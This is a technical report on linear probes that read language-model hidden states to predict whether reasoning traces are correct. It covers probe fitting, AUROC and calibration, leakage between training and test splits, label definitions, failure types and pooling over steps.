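# Linear probes for reasoning quality: averaging activations over steps, and whether they read correctness or style

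## What a linear probe on a reasoning trace is

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. The network stays unchanged. The probes in this report use activations from large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They are meant to predict, from the activations alone, whether the reasoning ends in a right or wrong answer.

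Linear probes are often good at telling correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model that ranks a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one about 95% of the time. The significance of such a figure depends on which activations the probe uses and how researchers test it.

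### Tokens, hidden states, steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer computes something from the vector and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then adds the result to what was there before. In the notation of Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, slightly simplified:

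xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (what layer l computes)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a vector called a hidden state. The model's design fixes the vector's length, which is 2,048 numbers in the 2.6-billion-parameter model that *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Numbering usually starts at layer 0, the vector before any layer has processed it. Results depend a good deal on which layer a researcher picks.

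A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Researchers can therefore let the model finish writing, then collect the activations in a single pass over the full text. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) does this and notes that the states are identical to those produced during generation. Because the problem statement comes first in the text, every hidden state in the solution can also carry information about it, which causes a problem discussed later.

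A trace is all the reasoning text a model writes in one attempt at a problem. A step is one segment of a trace, and where it ends is partly a matter of convention. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at blank lines, then merges neighbouring pieces until each has at least 400 tokens. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also splits at blank lines, but it merges paragraphs into larger chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, and it starts a new line of reasoning at words such as "wait" or "alternatively".

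A linear probe takes one vector as input, but a trace of a thousand tokens has a thousand hidden states at every layer. Yuan and colleagues keep only the state at the last token. Kirin averages the states over token positions. A third option is to average the hidden states within each step to get a step average, then average the step averages to get the trace average.

### Two ways to fit a direction

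A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the vector h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get a score, s = w·h + b. The weights w form a direction in the space of hidden states, and only the component of h along that direction affects the score. The logistic function then turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which one can treat as the probability that the trace is correct.

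Logistic regression, the most common method, looks for the w and b that minimise a loss. With y = 1 for a correct trace and y = 0 for an incorrect one, the loss that Yuan and colleagues use is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ( yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ) + (1/2C) ‖w‖²

The sum is small when correct traces get a p near 1 and incorrect ones a p near 0. The last term is the L2 penalty, which penalizes large weights more heavily when C is smaller. Yuan and colleagues set C = 0.1. Before fitting the probe, they rescale every coordinate to the same spread, because the penalty would otherwise fall unevenly on coordinates with different units.

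The other method, difference of means, needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average vector of the incorrect traces from the average vector of the correct ones and uses the result, w = μ₊ − μ₋, as the direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for this method in *The Geometry of Truth* because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents a property, even when that direction is simple.

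Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions in the same data, as a made-up example with two coordinates shows. Suppose correctness shifts a hidden state by +1 or −1 along the first axis, and the subject of the problem independently adds (2, 2) for geometry or (−2, −2) for algebra. Correct traces then lie at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and incorrect ones at (1, 2) and (−3, −2). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the axis of correctness, but it is a mediocre classifier because it scores an incorrect geometry trace above a correct algebra trace. Logistic regression with a light penalty gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of subject and separates the traces perfectly, but is 45 degrees away from the axis of correctness. The second direction is better for prediction, while the first is the better guess at how the model represents correctness.

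As the penalty grows, the logistic direction approaches that of the difference of means, because near w = 0 the loss falls fastest along μ₊ − μ₋. Conversely, Marks and Tegmark turn the difference of means into a good classifier for data like the training data by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis.

On real activations, how closely the two directions match varies. The usual measure is their cosine, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for compassion and honesty in two models and finds mean cosines from 0.80 to 0.99, with the lowest value where the two classes overlap most. In medical question answering, Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear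 Steering*, found cosines of only 0.23 to 0.54. Both kinds of direction still sorted three types of failure about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

But a low cosine between two probes can be misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) points out that hidden states with 8,192 coordinates vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions, and the remaining thousands add noise to the comparison. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the data removes this problem and gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. The weighted cosine predicted how well a truth probe carries over to other kinds of statement with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine.

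### Ranking and calibration

Most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a probe scores a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. Take six traces:

| Trace | Answer | Score | Score halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| B | correct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | incorrect | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| D | correct | 0.40 | 0.20 |
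| E | incorrect | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| F | incorrect | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Three correct and three incorrect traces make nine pairs. A and B outrank all three incorrect traces, and D outranks E and F but not C. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89.

A probe can reach high accuracy by always predicting the more common label, but this doesn't raise its AUROC. In one of Kirin's runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, about 94% of the answers with a readable result were correct. A probe that labeled every answer correct would be about 94% accurate on those answers, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

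The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it at 0.89, although the last column now gives every trace a score below 0.5 and half of the traces are correct. The halved scores are no longer calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 80% of the traces with a score near 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error measures this by sorting traces into bins by score and averaging the gap between the mean score and the share of correct traces in each bin. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, depends on both order and calibration, and it worsens from 0.16 to 0.24 in the table.

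In practice, too, a probe can rank traces well and still be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe on logic puzzles and another on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested both on AIME. The logic probe had an AUROC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.31, while the AIME probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.10. Either probe can be used to pick the best of several traces, but a rule such as "stop reasoning once the score passes 0.9" needs the calibrated one.

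### Why the test needs new problems

A perfect score on the training data is uninformative here because a linear probe can fit any labels when the hidden states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose 100 such states have 2,048 coordinates each, and each is labelled +1 or −1, even at random. Weights that reproduce the labels must satisfy 100 equations, w·hᵢ = yᵢ, in 2,048 unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution. Some linear probe therefore separates the 100 traces without error under each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, nearly all of which are meaningless. Controls that fit probes to shuffled labels build on this fact. The L2 penalty limits the size of the weights but doesn't add the data needed to determine them.

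Yuan and colleagues train their probes on 100 problems. They test them by five-fold cross-validation, in which a probe fitted to four fifths of the data scores the remaining fifth, and then on 200 separate problems. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.918 in cross-validation to 0.724 on the separate problems. For the 3-billion model it barely changed (0.953 and 0.956), and for an 8-billion Llama model it rose from 0.703 to 0.811. They had picked the layer with the best cross-validated score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. That may explain part of the fall, but it can't explain the rise. A hundred traces are probably too few to estimate the AUROC precisely.

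Overfitting can also produce false findings about the directions. When Liu deleted three directions from the hidden states, the accuracy of sorting failures into three categories dropped from 51.4% to 25.8%, so those directions seemed to hold all the information. With directions taken from one half of the data and tested on the other, the drop was 0.2 points.

A probe should also be tested on problems that were not in its training set, because researchers usually sample several traces per problem, and each carries information about its problem. Suppose a model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest. A probe that only memorized the usual outcome for each problem would reach an AUROC of 1 on new traces of old problems and 0.5 on new problems. When traces are split at random, almost all test traces come from old problems. With four traces per problem and 30% of traces set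 aside for testing, a test trace has no counterpart in the training set only if the other three traces of its problem also landed in the test set, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. Subhnil and colleagues found that 97.6% of the test traces in a split of this kind shared a problem with a training trace.

How much damage this does varies. In their case the AUROC barely changed, from 0.814 and 0.809 for two model sizes under a split by problem to 0.8165 for both under the random split. The random split had a larger effect on how much more often the probe misses wrong traces that became hopeless partway than wrong traces that were still salvageable at the end. For the smaller model, it raised that difference from 0.037 to 0.085, past the threshold of 0.08 that they had fixed beforehand. Their probe is a small transformer with over 15 million parameters, so the effect may not carry over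 to linear probes. Liu saw a drop of less than one point after switching to a split by question. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found agreement to within 0.003 AUROC across five models.

Kirin reports that leakage between related items inflated the results in earlier versions of the same work. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a similar correction, made after a question's first attempt had ended up in the training set and its retry in the test set. Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used pairs of near-identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one text of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, compared with 0.56 when pairs were kept together. Nobody can tell in advance how leakage will affect a score, and splitting by problem takes almost no effort,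 so results without it deserve less trust.

Even when the data is split by problem, a probe can score well by detecting which problems look hard, because hard problems produce more wrong answers. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) observe in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* that, for short factual answers, a detector that gives every answer to a question the same score can reach a high AUROC across all questions, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within any question.

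### Where the idea came from

Researchers commonly trace the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2016 fitted linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of neural networks. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which credits them, notes that a probe tests only whether information is present in the hidden states, not whether the model uses it.

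Around 2023, researchers turned to probing for truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's activations, and Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction of truth without using labels. Critics soon found that probes like Azaria and Mitchell's failed on statements containing the word "not". In response, Marks and Tegmark probed LLaMA 2 models using cleaner data, made up of simple sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" and their negations. They also measured how truth correlated with the probability the largest model assigned to the text, and found a correlation of 0.85 for the plain sentences and −0.63 for the negated ones. A probe fitted only to the plain sentences might therefore detect likely text rather than truth.

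Probes on long reasoning traces followed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues used open-weight models trained to reason at length, and predicted whether each intermediate answer in a trace was correct. Their probe could include a hidden layer, but in many cases the best settings they found had none, which made the probe linear. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 on logic puzzles to 0.84 on competition mathematics. Chen and colleagues probed single steps, using attention heads (components inside a layer) instead of the residual stream. Probes on the best heads distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones with up to 85% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues then probed whole traces and labeled each by whether its final answer was correct, which is only one of several possible measures of good reasoning.

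Probes on reasoning traces can have the same problem that Marks and Tegmark measured. In Kirin's first test on GSM8K, the model could write at most 224 tokens per solution. A rerun on other problems from the same set showed the effect of that limit: 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with 224 tokens, and 94.2% of the readable answers did with 448. Many solutions labeled incorrect had been cut off before they were finished. A probe fitted to such labels can reach a respectable AUROC by detecting long-windedness, even on held-out problems with a clean split, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish this from detecting bad reasoning. A probe that separates good traces from bad ones may therefore be reading correctness, or something that accompanies it, such as length, format, wording or an easy problem.

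## What counts as good reasoning: the answer, the steps, the chance of success, and style

Whether a probe reads correctness depends on what "correct" means. Researchers train probes, and the larger models that score reasoning step by step, on four kinds of label: whether the final answer is right, whether each step is valid, how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, and how a person or another model rates the reasoning. These labels can conflict for the same text, so a probe that predicts one well may predict another badly.

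### One problem, three solutions

Take a made-up problem. Of the 64 pupils in a school, 16 play chess. At the same rate, how many of 100 pupils would play? The answer is 25. Here are three possible traces:

| Step | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The share is 16/64. | The share is 16/64. | The share is 16/64. |
| 2 | Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. | Crossing out the 6 in both numbers gives 1/4. | Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/5. |
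| 3 | A quarter of 100 is 25. | A quarter of 100 is 25. | A fifth of 100 is 20. |

Judged by the final answer, A and B are correct and C is incorrect. This label is easy to compute because a program only has to compare one number with a reference, but it is the same for A and B. Step validity distinguishes them because step 2 of trace B is invalid. That step simplifies 16/64 by crossing out digits, which gives the right answer only by coincidence. The same method turns 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4.

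Trace C is hard to label because its second step is wrong, but its third follows correctly from the second. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by labeling prefixes (the text up to a given step) instead of single steps. A prefix that contains an error is wrong, and so is every longer one, so the task becomes finding the first error. This rule suits short solutions like these, but it needs adjusting for long traces in which the model corrects its own mistakes, and Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main analysis. They also train their scoring model on final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is, but Trace B is a counterexample to that principle.

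Real traces like B exist, but they may be less common than a count of errors suggests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in the last seven it was a numerical or algebraic mistake that didn't affect the conclusion. The count of eight depends heavily on the rubric, because raters in a pilot disagreed most about exploratory reasoning.

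*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists several ways a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If a problem asks only for a sum m + n, a wrong pair of numbers can have the same sum as the right pair, as 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 do. A model may round too early and still be correct because the answer needs only one decimal place. In another example, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, in the next step.

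### The chance of success

Continuation value looks forward instead of back. At step t, it is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from there:

Vₜ = P(correct final answer | problem, steps 1 to t)

Researchers estimate it by sampling N continuations from the same prefix, counting the K that end correctly, and taking K/N. With ten continuations per prefix, the three traces might give these made-up results:

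| Prefix | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| After step 2 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| After step 3 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |

The slip in C sharply lowers the value. The one success after it could be a continuation that rechecks the division. The invalid step in B doesn't lower the value at all, because 1/4 leads to 25 however it was reached. Jia and colleagues object to such labels because a step's score reflects what comes after it, not whether the step itself is right. A valid step can also lower the value, for instance if it begins a long calculation in which the model often slips. The value also depends on the model, since one that rechecks its arithmetic more often would do better after C's slip.

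The estimate is also noisy, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. If the continuations are independent, the standard deviation of K/N is √(V(1 − V)/N). For V = 0.5, this is 0.18 with eight continuations and still 0.125 with sixteen. A prefix with a true value of 0.2 will produce no successes in eight tries 17% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. Li and colleagues therefore train their model to predict a distribution over V that makes the observed count K likely, instead of treating K/N as the true value.

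### Ratings and style

A rating can come from a person or from a language model that follows a rubric. It can capture qualities that the other labels miss, but it often mixes validity with presentation. In the rubric from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a sound and accurate solution scores 3, one with a minor slip in the final calculation scores 2, and one with steps in an illogical order scores 1. On such a scale, trace C might score higher than a scrambled copy of trace A, even though only the scrambled copy has the right answer.

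Even rubrics meant to measure validity can end up partly measuring style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) has a language model look for the earliest flawed step in a solution, whether or not the answer is right. Trace B should fail this kind of check. But the list of flaws includes skipping intermediate steps. "16/64 is a quarter, so 25" might therefore fail too, even though nothing in it is wrong.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, try to rate reasoning separately from whether the answer is right. They use only traces with right answers and have a language model compare them in pairs on four criteria. Two criteria concern coherence and valid steps. The other two concern efficiency, and a trace does worse on them if it has needless branches, redundant wording or unnecessary hedging. Although the scoring model trained on these comparisons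 never saw a right answer compared with a wrong one, using it to choose among new traces improved results by up to 19.3%, so higher ratings tend to go with right answers.

From here on, style means the features of a trace that could change while every inference stays the same. Trace A would make the same argument if it read "Okay, 16 out of 64, divide both by 16, that's a quarter, so 25!" Formatting, hedges and connecting words are style as long as no inference depends on them. Length is only partly style, because a trace can be long from padding or from extra reasoning. The word "wait" is style on its own, but if the model then recalculates the fraction, that is a new inference and can change the answer. Problem difficulty is not style, although a probe meant to detect correctness can just as easily detect difficulty instead.

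Validity and style can vary independently, which gives four cases. The last two columns show the scores from an ideal probe for validity and from a probe that reads only style:

| Reasoning | Writing | Correctness probe | Style probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | good | high | high |
| valid | bad | high | low |
| invalid | good | low | high |
| invalid | bad | low | low |

A perfect probe for final answers would match the correctness column except on traces like B, which it would score high.

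The two probes differ only in the middle rows, so if those rows are rare, a style probe can look like a good correctness probe. Suppose 40 of 50 valid traces and 10 of 50 invalid ones are well written. A probe that gives 1 to every well-written trace and 0 to the rest ranks the valid trace higher in 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.80, even though its score depends only on style. On the 20 traces in the middle rows, where the valid traces are badly written and the invalid ones are well written, its AUROC would be 0.

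Researchers can also make such traces on purpose. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) has a language model insert one plausible error into a correct solution and keep all other steps the same. The new trace has a wrong answer but almost exactly the original style, much like trace C.

### Three ways to be wrong

Wrong answers also differ from one another, and a label based on the final answer hides this. Subhnil and colleagues studied these differences in two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, sampling 144,000 traces from each on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. For the traces that ended in a wrong answer, they estimated the continuation value at about every second step, using 8 or 16 continuations each time.

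For each step they then take the best value at that step or any later one:

V*ₜ = max Vₛ over all s ≥ t

With the maximum, a temporary dip doesn't count as a loss if the trace recovers. Suppose the values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.05 and 0 from step 0 (the bare problem) to step 4. Then V* is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0. Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as unrecoverable once V* is at or below 0.1, which happens here at step 3.

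This sorts the wrong traces into three types. A capability gap is unrecoverable from step 0. A near miss stays recoverable to the end, so another attempt could succeed. A PIT, like the trace in the example, is recoverable at first but becomes unrecoverable at one step, the fatal step. Among 20,590 wrong traces from the 8B model on held-out problems, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were PITs and 9% were near misses.

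The main probe in the study, which they call the confidence probe, learns from final answers only. This is the small transformer mentioned earlier, and it reads hidden states at one token position per step instead of averaging them. Its AUROC of 0.81 is only a little above that of a classifier that sees nothing but features of the text. The probe misses a wrong trace if, at the end, it gives the trace at least a 50% chance of being right. It missed these shares:

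| Type of wrong trace | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| PIT | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

Such high miss rates are compatible with the AUROC. About 83% of the 8B model's traces are correct, so even a calibrated probe gives most traces a score above 0.5. More surprisingly, the probe misses traces that are beyond saving more often than those that another attempt would save. For the 8B model, a difference of 12.5 points between PITs and near misses remains after adjusting for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best value at step 0. For the 4B model, the adjusted difference is smaller than the minimum set in advance.

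One possible explanation is that the probe detects whether the model has settled on an answer. Late in a PIT, at most about one continuation in ten still gets the right answer, so the model may have settled on a wrong one, while late in a near miss the outcome is still open. If the model has also usually settled on an answer by the end of a correct trace, a probe trained to detect correctness might give settled traces high scores, and so score PITs above near misses. The experiment doesn't test this.

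A second probe on the same hidden states gave the opposite order. Its training labels were final answers for correct traces and continuation success rates for wrong ones. For the 8B model, the confidence probe scores a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time, while the second probe does so 40% of the time. Besides their labels, the probes differ in which steps they can use at each point, how much weight each step gets in training, and the training schedule, so Subhnil and colleagues say they can't attribute the reversal to the labels alone. They do suspect the labels, because a near miss by definition still has a success rate above 0.1 at its last measured point. Training the confidence probe's design on the second set of labels would help show whether the labels caused the reversal, but they did not run that experiment. Until someone does, neither order should be treated as a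 fact about how the model represents failure.

### Finding the fatal step

If hidden states track the quality of reasoning, a probe might find the fatal step. Fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so a length rule that always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through is hard to beat.

For the 4B model, a probe trained on the fatal steps themselves came within two steps of the target in 46.3% of 2,289 test traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. It failed to beat the rule in all ten training runs. For the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe trained on success rates, which reached 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule. The confidence probe's score in the 8B model does drop slightly at the fatal step, where it is 0.005 lower than at other steps in a similar position.

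The probes still seem to pick up something besides length, since averaging the predictions of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one of two training setups. Noise in the labels may hide more of what the hidden states contain. When Subhnil and colleagues labeled 815 PITs twice, using a different set of continuations each time, 84 got a different type the second time. An error in the token positions also meant that, for about half of the traces, the state used for the last step came from an earlier step.

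A linear classifier in the same study is closer to a probe on averaged activations. It is a logistic regression trained to distinguish problems labeled as capability gaps from those labeled as PITs, using activations summed over the tokens of one wrong trace. For the 8B model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.646 with hidden states as input, below the 0.666 of the best baseline without hidden states. The AUROC rose to 0.721 with transcoder activations as input. Transcoders approximate part of a layer's computation using a much larger number of features, most of them inactive. Subhnil and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the larger number of inputs explains part of the gain.

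### When the label is wrong

All of these comparisons assume that the labels are right. That assumption failed badly in Kirin's first GSM8K test because of its 224-token limit. In the rerun, the original procedure labeled 747 of 2,400 answers incorrect when they were right, and these made up roughly four fifths of the "incorrect" class. More data would not fix this, because the errors fall mostly on long traces rather than at random.

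Kirin found another problem in the same test. To keep the correct number out of the probe's input, the procedure cut each text where that number first appeared, unless the final-answer line came earlier. But the same number also determined the label. A solution that reached the correct number could therefore end earlier than one that never did, so the text's endpoint could reveal the label.

Raising the limit and leaving out unreadable answers removes most of the false labels, but the remaining traces are no longer typical because the longest ones are missing. If the model gets 94% of the rest right, there are also few wrong answers to train the probe on.

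Grading errors matter less in Subhnil and colleagues' data. Their grader marked some answers of "true" wrong because the reference had "yes", and correcting such cases changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. It also marked answers wrong when it couldn't parse them, including nearly 3,000 from capability gaps and PITs in the 8B model's data. Even without these traces, the probe missed capability gaps and PITs more often than near misses.

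Token limits may be a bigger problem for their continuation values. The models could write about 16,000 tokens in a trace but only 4,096 in each continuation. A continuation that reaches this limit presumably counts as a failure, so some of the capability gaps may be problems the model could have solved with more tokens.

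## What averaging over steps keeps and what it loses

A linear probe needs one vector per trace, and averaging the hidden states over steps is a simple way to get one. Averaging strengthens signals that run through the whole trace, such as its style or the problem's difficulty, but weakens signals that appear in only one step, as an arithmetic error may.

### Three averages

Take a trace with T steps, in which step t has nₜ tokens with hidden states hₜᵢ at the chosen layer. The step average is

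mₜ = (1/nₜ) Σᵢ hₜᵢ

and the trace average is the mean of the step averages:

m = (1/T) Σₜ mₜ

Many researchers ignore the steps and average over all N tokens at once, as Kirin does. This token average is also a weighted mean of the step averages:

a = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ hₜᵢ = Σₜ (nₜ/N) mₜ

Every step has the same weight, 1/T, in the trace average, but in the token average a step's weight grows with its length. Suppose three steps have 10, 10 and 80 tokens. The long step has a weight of one third in the trace average and 0.8 in the token average. If a probe gives the three step averages scores of 2, 2 and −1, the trace average scores 1 and the token average scores −0.4. With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies the trace as correct from the trace average and incorrect from the token average.

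Neither weighting is right in general, since a long step may contain more reasoning or just more padding. The trace average also depends on where the steps end. If the 80-token step is cut into eight 10-token steps, all steps have the same length and the two averages become identical. Studies that split the same text by different rules can therefore get different trace averages but the same token average.

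### Averaging activations or averaging scores

A linear probe gives the average of several vectors the same score as the average of their scores. For s(h) = w·h + b,

s(m) = w·((1/T) Σₜ mₜ) + b = (1/T) Σₜ (w·mₜ + b) = (1/T) Σₜ s(mₜ)

The constant b can move inside the sum because the average of T copies of b is b. The proof works for any weights that add up to 1, so it also covers the token average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines mean pooling as scoring every token and then averaging the scores. With a linear probe, this average equals the score of the average activation, and the individual scores show which tokens contributed to it.

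The equality holds only for one fixed probe. A probe fitted to trace averages usually has different weights from one fitted to single tokens, because averages vary less than single hidden states and vary in different directions.

Averaging step scores can rank traces differently from averaging the probabilities that the logistic function produces from those scores. Suppose one trace has step scores of 4 and −2, and another has 0.5 and 0.5. The first has the higher mean score, 1 compared with 0.5. But its probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.55, while the second trace has a mean probability of 0.62. The order reverses because increasing an already high score barely raises its probability, which is close to 1.

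The order of pooling and scoring can also change the result when pooling takes a maximum. Take two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a probe with weights (1, −1) and no constant term. The states score 1 and −1, so the highest score is 1. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives the vector (1, 1), which scores 0. Researchers call both procedures max pooling, but results from one may not apply to the other.

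### Diffuse signals and single errors

In a simple model of averaging, each step's probe score has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, and wrong traces differ from correct ones only by an upward shift of δ in the scores of one or more steps. Averaging T scores reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√T.

If only one step shifts, the mean shifts by δ/T. The separation, which is the shift divided by the standard deviation, is then

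(δ/T) / (σ/√T) = δ/(σ√T)

If every step shifts by δ, so does the mean, and the separation is

δ / (σ/√T) = δ√T/σ

Longer traces therefore make a single shifted step harder to detect and a shift in every step easier. For normally distributed noise, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the separation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With T = 16, a shift of 2σ in one step gives a separation of 0.5, and a shift of 0.25σ in every step gives 1.0. The table compares averaging with two other ways to read the same scores:

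| What the probe uses | AUROC, one step shifted by 2σ | AUROC, every step shifted by 0.25σ |
|---|---|---|
| One shifted step | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Mean of all step scores | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Highest step score | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Reaching the AUROC of 0.92 requires knowing which step contains the error. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the 16 steps, always reading the same step gives an AUROC of only 0.53. Taking the highest step score works better than averaging here, but it also picks up the largest noise in the 16 steps.

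The mean depends only on the total shift across steps. In a sixteen-step solution, a shift of 2σ in one step changes the mean as much as a shift of 0.125σ in every step. Style can easily add up because it affects the wording of every step. So can difficulty, since every hidden state in the solution can carry information about the problem. A trace average may therefore be a good input for predicting correctness and still give style and difficulty an advantage over the logic of a single step.

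However, an error may also spread, because later hidden states depend on the earlier text. A wrong number that the model keeps using could shift the scores of all the steps that follow. Subhnil and colleagues found that fatal steps tend to come about three quarters of the way through a trace, which would leave four steps in a trace of sixteen. If the score of each of those four steps shifts by σ, the separation is 1.0, as high as for the diffuse shift in the table. We would need experiments to find out how far errors spread through real activations.

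Correlated noise weakens both signals. If the noise in any two steps has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is

(σ²/T)(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

For T = 16 and ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.59σ instead of 0.25σ. The AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.62 for a shift in every step, and from 0.64 to 0.56 for a shift in one step. Longer traces also stop helping much. Even with infinitely many steps, the AUROC for a shift in every step would reach only 0.63.

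This kind of correlation can come from anything that stays the same through a trace, such as its topic. A probe with thousands of coordinates can cancel some of it, as logistic regression cancelled the subject in the earlier geometry and algebra example. If the constant feature also predicts the label, as difficulty does, training may lead the probe to use it instead. These numbers are only an illustration, since the noise in real step scores may not be normal or the same size in every step.

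Averaging also discards the order of the steps. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 have the same mean as 1, 0 and −1, although the first trace seems to be improving and the second getting worse. Averaging also discards how coordinates vary together from token to token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) keeps this information by pooling the coordinates' covariances instead of their means.

### How the pooling methods compare

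A pooling method is any rule for turning many hidden states into one vector or score. The larger comparisons of these methods cover properties other than the correctness of reasoning, so they can test the logic of the simple model but can't show which method is best for reasoning traces.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 text properties, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages had 300 to 500 tokens. The best method averages within segments and then across them, much like a trace average, and reached a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Every method scored above 0.90 on six easy properties, including academic tone and bureaucratic style. On six properties of medium difficulty, such as frustration and numerical precision, the best method beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

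Hedging, contrast and causation, however, stayed close to chance. For these, Agarwal created the negative examples by removing or replacing the relevant words in the positive ones, so the two texts differ in only a few places. Dilution may explain part of this result but not all of it, because a reference method that picks out influential tokens also stayed near chance. The negative examples for the academic and bureaucratic passages came from different sources, which also gives a probe more differences to use. On average, the pooling method mattered much less than how the direction was computed, which changed the AUROC by 0.15.

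Using only the last token did much worse than averaging in a study of harmful answers. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations during reasoning to predict whether its final response would be harmful. Their probes pass each hidden state through a small nonlinear network before pooling. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, the mean AUROC was 0.925 with max pooling, 0.913 with average pooling and 0.720 with the last token.

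Part of that gap probably comes from a mismatch between training and testing. Most of the probes were trained on other text, such as examples inserted into a template. For the seven probes trained on the models' own reasoning and responses, scores average about 0.86 with the last token and about 0.95 with average pooling, so the gap is roughly half as large. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a related problem when it fitted a direction at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. This shows that the direction doesn't transfer well to other positions, and a direction fitted to all tokens might do better.

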